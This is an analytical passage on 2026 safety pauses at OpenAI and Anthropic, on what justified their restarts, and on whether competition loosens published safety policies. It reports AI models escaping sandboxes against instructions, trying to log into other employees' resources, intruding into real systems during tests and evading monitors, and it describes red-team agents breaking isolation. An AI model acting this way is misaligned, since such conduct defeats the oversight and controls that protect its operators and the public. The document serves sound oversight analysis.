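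CISA's guidance is not binding. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* reports that the EU's Machinery Regulation will start to cover AI-based safety functions on 20 January 2027, and that these functions will soon need a notified body, an organisation authorised to check products against EU rules.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026 because of what their models had done. The table covers the pauses most relevant to restarting.

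| What stopped | Trigger | Length | Restart condition | Who judged it met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal use of a long-running model | The model got around its sandbox and other controls | Not published; access returned several weeks before 20 July | New safeguards performed well in a replay of past failures | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's training of models meant for release | The Hugging Face breach | Two weeks; the largest run stayed on hold until 28 August | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and more evidence of aligned behaviour | OpenAI |
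| OpenAI's training and internal use of its frontier models | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | 11 days, ending on 1 October | Confidence in "additional safeguards" | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Claude's intrusions into real systems during tests | Several weeks for external tests; briefly for internal ones | Live monitoring, stronger isolation and new practices for outside testers | Anthropic |
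| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | The same intrusions | Several weeks; some remained paused on 31 August | A new classifier, plus manual review for some environments | Anthropic |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) gives the most detailed account of a restart test. Staff had told a model to post its results only on the company's internal Slack. The model instead spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could post them publicly on GitHub, where the task's instructions had told participants to submit their work. OpenAI suspended the model, trained it to remember instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved.

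The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. But one missed action was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to stop on that machine if the command hadn't timed out. In another, the model tried without good reason to log in to other employees' computing resources. Plant staff would probably treat a near miss of this kind as a reason for further checks. The replay also covered only known failures, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour. OpenAI based its decision to restart on evidence that was narrow and that it had assessed itself.

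The August pause consisted of several pauses. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that after the Hugging Face breach, the company first stopped research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then decided separately for each workload whether it could resume. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment.

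This resembles a careful plant start-up, and it took substantial resources. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The company published no measure of how much evidence would be enough to justify a restart. When it restarted the large run on 28 August, it said the new safety and security requirements were in place. It also reported that Astra never tried to attack surrounding systems in tests where the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of cases. That result is encouraging about Astra, but the restarted run was for later versions.

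### The September pause and its end

OpenAI paused again about three weeks later. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. OpenAI later said the trigger was the research model's escape to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, so it must have begun around 20 September, before the public heard of it.

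OpenAI has ended the pause, but it explained the restart only on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Before restarting, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped sandboxes, reached the live internet and communicated with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI says it fixed these weaknesses and found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing. This was a real test of the safeguards, but "trivially" does not rule out harder routes.

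The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had also found flaws in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

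OpenAI has since made its conditions stricter. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, the company says it trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

### Restarting before the diagnosis is complete

Anthropic restarted most of its work by 31 August. Reuters quotes the company as saying external evaluations had stopped for "several weeks". Anthropic found the intrusions on 24 July, so if the pause began after the discovery, it lasted at most 38 days.

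By then the company had dealt with the immediate cause, an open internet connection that nobody had checked. It now asks outside testers to verify isolation before each evaluation and to have the model try to escape under close supervision. They should also confirm that the task can be solved, because agents often look for another way when it can't.

Anthropic had not finished working out why Claude carried on despite signs that the systems it was attacking were real. Its alignment assessment was still in progress, and METR's independent review was only planned. In its later diagnosis, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not warned of misalignment this severe. Restarting with better containment was defensible because containment can limit the harm from a fault nobody understands yet, but the new barriers had to work while the underlying fault was still there.

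An earlier stoppage at Anthropic had a clearer restart condition. In April the company froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models train, for about a month. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, and every environment that needed fixing had to pass a new review before it could be used in another training run. But the process still depended on reviewers' judgment. They sometimes dismissed the automated monitors' flags as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

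### Evidence or schedule

The restarts don't seem to have been driven by schedule alone. OpenAI kept its largest run on hold after other training had resumed, and Anthropic left some environments off when most were running again. A company concerned only with meeting a deadline would have had little reason to hold these back. However, most of the published evidence is about containment and monitoring, and much less is about whether the models' behaviour had changed.

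None of the pauses in the table needed an outsider's agreement to end, whereas Fable 5's suspension in June lasted until the government lifted its order. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The leaders who answer for lost time therefore also decide whether the safeguards are sufficient. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave their leaders a commercial reason to hurry but doesn't prove that anyone shortened a pause.

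Eleven days may be enough for a company that can have large numbers of agents attack its defences, or it may be too short to understand what the agents found. September's escape is more informative than the length of the pauses, because it came only 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run under requirements meant to keep risky work off the internet. The research system involved may have met those requirements, in which case they were too weak. Or OpenAI may not yet have applied them to that system, or someone may have changed its configuration afterwards. It isn't clear from the public accounts which of these happened, and each would need a different fix.

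The prediction therefore has some support from July, when OpenAI resumed evaluations without understanding what its agents were doing. The later pauses neither confirm nor refute it. To make the next pause easier to judge, a company could publish its restart condition on the day it stops, name who will decide, and report the test results before it restarts. Outsiders could then see whether the company met the condition or changed it while the shutdown was costing money.

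## Whether competition and cost loosen safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic lost time during the pauses of 2026 while their rivals kept working. The sixth prediction is that companies will relax safeguards because of this kind of pressure, rather than because new evidence shows that a safeguard is unnecessary. Barkett and colleagues propose testing this on the companies' published safety policies, which are dated and change often. Revisions should follow new safety information if a company is learning, and competitive events, such as a rival's release, if it is drifting.

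### How to code a revision

A researcher who wanted to run this test could record four things about each revision:

1. Date: take every revision from the company's own changelog before looking at the news, so that the list isn't limited to revisions that fit a theory.
2. Direction: split the revision into separate provisions. A provision is looser if it permits something the old text forbade, and stricter if it forbids something the old text permitted.
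3. Stated reason: note what the company gave as its reason at the time.
4. Nearby events: search a fixed period, such as the previous 30 days, for safety findings and for competitors' moves.

The person who judges the direction shouldn't know what else happened that month, and a second person should repeat the work.

Barkett and colleagues also expect drift to show in the wording, with procedures becoming more permissive and provisions for adjusting to competitors more entrenched. Under learning, they expect companies to qualify or strengthen their capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. But a qualification can also loosen a threshold. In July 2026, Anthropic made one of its thresholds clearer and also harder to reach by specifying when it would consider AI research automated enough to cross it. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible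 Scaling Policy*, steady or slowing AI progress would not cross the threshold, even if it were dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools.

Nearby events can mislead because there is nearly always one to find. Suppose competitors make 20 important releases a year at random times. The chance that any given date has at least one in the previous 30 days is:

1 − e^(−20 × 30 / 365) ≈ 0.81

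If there are also 12 important safety findings a year, the chance of finding one is about 63%, and the chance of finding both a rival's release and a safety finding is about 51%. A researcher could therefore attribute about half of all revisions to either one. To avoid this, the researcher can compare revisions with randomly chosen dates, or check whether companies loosen their policies more often than they tighten them soon after a rival's release.

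Some revisions follow neither kind of event. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies, found that five large developers published or updated their safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. These revisions need a third category, because a company obeying a new law may be neither learning nor drifting.

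A company has a stake in how it explains changes to its safeguards, and its explanations may be inconsistent. When OpenAI announced stronger safeguards on 18 August 2026, it wrote in its post that the Hugging Face breach was one of two developments that had made the work more urgent. Fortune (2026) reported that the company told journalists the same day that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Both statements could be true if the work was already planned, but a researcher classifying the reasons for the change would record them differently.

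### Anthropic's narrower promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced it with a narrower commitment.

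Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now requires the company to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of every competitor, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses its lead. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it must delay until it matches them. The policy does not commit Anthropic to delay when it is in a close race and at least one rival is careless, which is when the pressure to release would be greatest.

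In the policy, Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem. If one company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. It therefore relaxed the promise in response to competition it expected, a cause that a search for recent events could miss.

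In a post about the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The first is new information about safety testing, but it doesn't show that the models are less dangerous. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure. The third has some independent support, since a report by the research organisation RAND found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. This admission is more credible than a flattering explanation would be, because a company gains little by making it.

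The change loosened a promise about future models but left existing safeguards in place. Anthropic still commits to maintaining or improving its protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. It also added regular risk reports, which outside experts must review in some circumstances. In April, it clarified that it can still pause when the policy doesn't require it, and that summer it paused some of its training. The industrial equivalent would be a plant that changed its rules for when to shut down but kept its automatic trips in service.

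The RSP had loosened in smaller ways before. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had completed a set of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months, which it said would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. A plant that doubled the interval between proof tests would roughly double a trip's average probability of failure on demand. AI evaluations check for new abilities rather than worn parts, but a longer interval still gives a dangerous ability more time to go unnoticed.

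In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to stop some further kinds of insider, such as sophisticated employees acting alone. It argued that the relevant threats didn't justify the protection. But it first had to meet the standard that same month, so convenience is also a plausible motive. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that requirements changed "somewhat when inconvenient". Other revisions made the policy stricter. The March 2025 version added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, and in April 2026 a trust that helps oversee Anthropic gained the power to approve its outside reviewers.

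### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI wrote competition into its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and lacks comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what has happened, and three conditions apply:

- the adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
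- OpenAI must acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support this claim

The third condition sets a low floor. If the rival blocked 50% of harmful requests, OpenAI could cut its own rate from 95% to 51% and still be more protective than the rival. The first condition would have to prevent this, and OpenAI would judge whether that condition had been met.

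Competitors can also influence decisions without the clause. OpenAI's internal advisory group considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, and the company does not have to announce that a rival's weakness affected the result. A researcher who looks only for public adjustments could therefore miss a more common way that competition influences these decisions.

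Coggins, Saeri and colleagues conclude in the title of their 2025 analysis, which Barkett and colleagues cite, that the framework "does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices". That is a severe conclusion, because the framework does require safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with high capabilities. But the company's own leaders decide whether those safeguards are good enough.

The same revision removed persuasion from the risks that the framework tracks. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI replied, in effect, that persuasion didn't meet the framework's definition of severe harm, and that the company still prohibited political manipulation and monitored its products for it. The Decoder noted that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI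 had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Shorter reviews suggest production pressure, but they don't show why OpenAI dropped persuasion.

### Decisions that cost OpenAI time

OpenAI's decisions in August and September 2026 are the best evidence against the prediction. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that, after tests over the previous few days, the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical cyberattack abilities in Astra. By 18 August OpenAI had announced its training pause and stricter security, which it said had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It is unusually clear when OpenAI learned of the risk, and the stricter safeguards followed soon after.

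OpenAI's existing commitment probably helped. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the critical level, which Fortune describes as a commitment to pause until they are ready. A written rule can therefore hold even when it becomes expensive to follow, which makes Anthropic's decision to narrow its own rule more significant. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before it had such a model, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August. The new version will be a useful test of whether cost loosens safeguards, because OpenAI will write it knowing how expensive the old one was to follow.

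In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 only weeks before the report, so OpenAI had a competitive reason to release Astra. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said it had held the model back to meet its safety standards, and acknowledged that its requirements slow releases.

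OpenAI probably delayed the release for business reasons as well as safety. Its agents had already broken into another company's systems, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, so another incident could have hurt it more than a late release. Having mixed motives doesn't make the decision less protective, but it suggests that companies will hold back a model more readily when its faults would embarrass them than when the harm would be hard to trace.

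### Eight decisions compared

The table applies the test to eight decisions, each reduced to one provision or action.

| Decision | Direction | Company's reason | Nearby event | Points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025: adds the clause on careless rivals | Looser | Rivals' weak safeguards could raise the overall risk | Reports of shortened safety reviews | Competition |
| Anthropic, May 2025: excludes more insiders from its security standard | Looser | The threat doesn't justify the protection | First use of the standard | Unclear |
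| Anthropic, February 2026: narrows its promise to pause | Looser | One company can't reduce the risk alone | "Heightened competition" | Competition |
| Anthropic, June 2026: ends zero data retention for its strongest models | Stricter | Some attacks span many requests | Release of more capable models | Safety information |
| Anthropic, August 2026: narrows Fable 5's biology classifier | Looser | Too many false positives | A more precise classifier | Unclear |
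| OpenAI, August 2026: pauses training and adds monitoring | Stricter | Safeguards must keep ahead of capabilities | Hugging Face breach and Astra's test results | Safety information |
| Anthropic, September 2026: restores zero retention for some customers | Looser | Regulated companies couldn't accept storage | OpenAI's competing system, 13 days earlier | Competition |
| OpenAI, September 2026: shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Stricter | The model didn't meet safety standards | Poor results in internal tests | Safety information |

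Three of the eight decisions point to competition, and all three loosened safeguards. Another three point to safety information, and all of them made safeguards stricter. The remaining two also loosened safeguards, but the reason is unclear. None of the five looser decisions clearly followed evidence that the danger was smaller than the company had thought, although the one about the biology classifier did follow better detection.

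If the three competitive and three safety explanations were assigned at random to these six decisions, they would match the directions this closely one time in 20. That figure would mean more if someone had chosen the decisions at random and coded the reasons without knowing the directions. These eight are among the best-documented decisions of two companies, and some are connected. OpenAI's August and September decisions both resulted from the same few months of incidents and tests of Astra.

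Two of the readings could easily change. Anthropic was already working on its replacement for zero retention before OpenAI announced a competing system, so that decision might belong with the unclear ones. Someone could also classify the narrower promise to pause as learning, because Anthropic had discovered how ambiguous its tests were. If both readings changed, only one decision would point to competition. The sample can show that companies sometimes loosen safeguards under competitive pressure and sometimes tighten them to their own disadvantage, but not which is more common.

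A complete count would help, but it would still be small. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, and several revisions loosened some provisions while tightening others. A researcher would need the policies of all the large developers and several more years of revisions to measure a trend with any confidence.

### Whether strictness moves users to less careful rivals

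Developers can argue for taking competition into account because a careful company that is much stricter than its rivals may lose users to a model with weaker safeguards, and the public may be less safe as a result. Loosening a safeguard could then reduce total harm.

How loosening a filter affects total harm depends on which users switch companies. Suppose people want to send 100 harmful requests to a careful company. Its current filter would miss 5 of them, a looser version would miss 20, and a rival's filter would miss 50.

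| What people with harmful requests do | Harmful answers with the strict filter | Harmful answers with the looser filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody goes to the rival | 5 | 20 |
| Half avoid the strict filter and go straight to the rival; nobody avoids the looser one | 27.5 | 20 |
| Everyone tries the careful company first, then takes blocked requests to the rival | 52.5 | 60 |

Loosening reduces harm only in the second case. With these figures, the looser filter is safer overall only if the strict one sends more than a third of harmful requests straight to the rival. The third case seems more realistic for determined attackers, who can try one model after another. The rival then undoes much of the protection the careful company's filter provides, but loosening that filter still increases harm.

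This calculation leaves out honest customers, who matter more to Anthropic's version of the argument. If they leave, a careful company loses revenue for safety research and influence over how the industry behaves. Anthropic warned that its June retention rule could harm its business, so the risk to revenue is real. But the loss of influence is hard to measure, and the company that makes the argument profits if people accept it. Two companies could also create the race they both fear if each loosens its safeguards because it expects the other to.

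Developers themselves propose common rules to keep competition from weakening safeguards. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI called for companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, so that careful companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage. It cited its own September pause as a step it had taken despite the competitive disadvantage. Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors depends on a similar idea, but it applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence of what those competitors do, which companies can't easily get from each other.

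### Outside checks on industry and AI

Chemical companies compete too, but OSHA's process safety rule applies to every site in the United States that holds enough of a hazardous substance, so a company that follows the rule knows its domestic competitors must follow it too. Outsiders also have several ways to discover and punish neglected safeguards, and most of these are weaker for AI.

| Check | In industry | For AI developers |
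|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Government inspectors examined five Gulf platforms and their bypass records | Mostly assessments on terms the developer has agreed |
| Penalties | Regulators can cite and fine operators | Large fines are possible in the EU; a voluntary accord carries none |
| Insurance | An insurer cut the Pasadena plant's premium after it repaired its alarms | Insurers' coverage of AI risks is still unsettled |
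| Published investigations | Independent public bodies investigate major accidents | Developers largely choose what outside investigators see |

The US National Transportation Safety Board is an example of the last check. Barkett and colleagues point out that it is independent of both the aviation regulator and the airlines, and publishes its findings in full. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI chose the dates it wanted them to examine.

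Third-party audits could fill part of this gap. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Developers who let outsiders see confidential information can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors examine particular systems and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because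 companies keep changing their models and the software around them. An auditor who found a classifier working on Monday would need continuous monitoring to vouch for it on Friday.

A state law such as the one in Illinois can make audits compulsory for developers. How much the law protects the public will depend on who selects the auditor, what the auditor may examine and what happens to a company that fails the audit. Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the European Commission can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. From August 2026 it can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

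A fine deters a company only if its size, multiplied by the chance of paying it, exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. If loosening a safeguard illegally earned the company €30 million, a 5% chance of the full fine would cancel the gain. A fine that large could deter the company, but the chance of detection could easily fall below 5% if nobody outside the company can tell that a safeguard has changed.

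The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is much weaker because it is voluntary. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and four other technology companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company that finds the auditor too expensive can withdraw without breaking the law. According to the Future of Life Institute, the companies' own policies also have "weak teeth", and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear authority to make decisions.

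Legal duties already seem to influence what companies include in their safety frameworks. After removing persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which covers harmful manipulation, to meet regulatory obligations. The new document may not restore the safeguards that persuasion would have had under the old policy, but OpenAI can't remove the subject from a legal obligation as easily as from its own policy.
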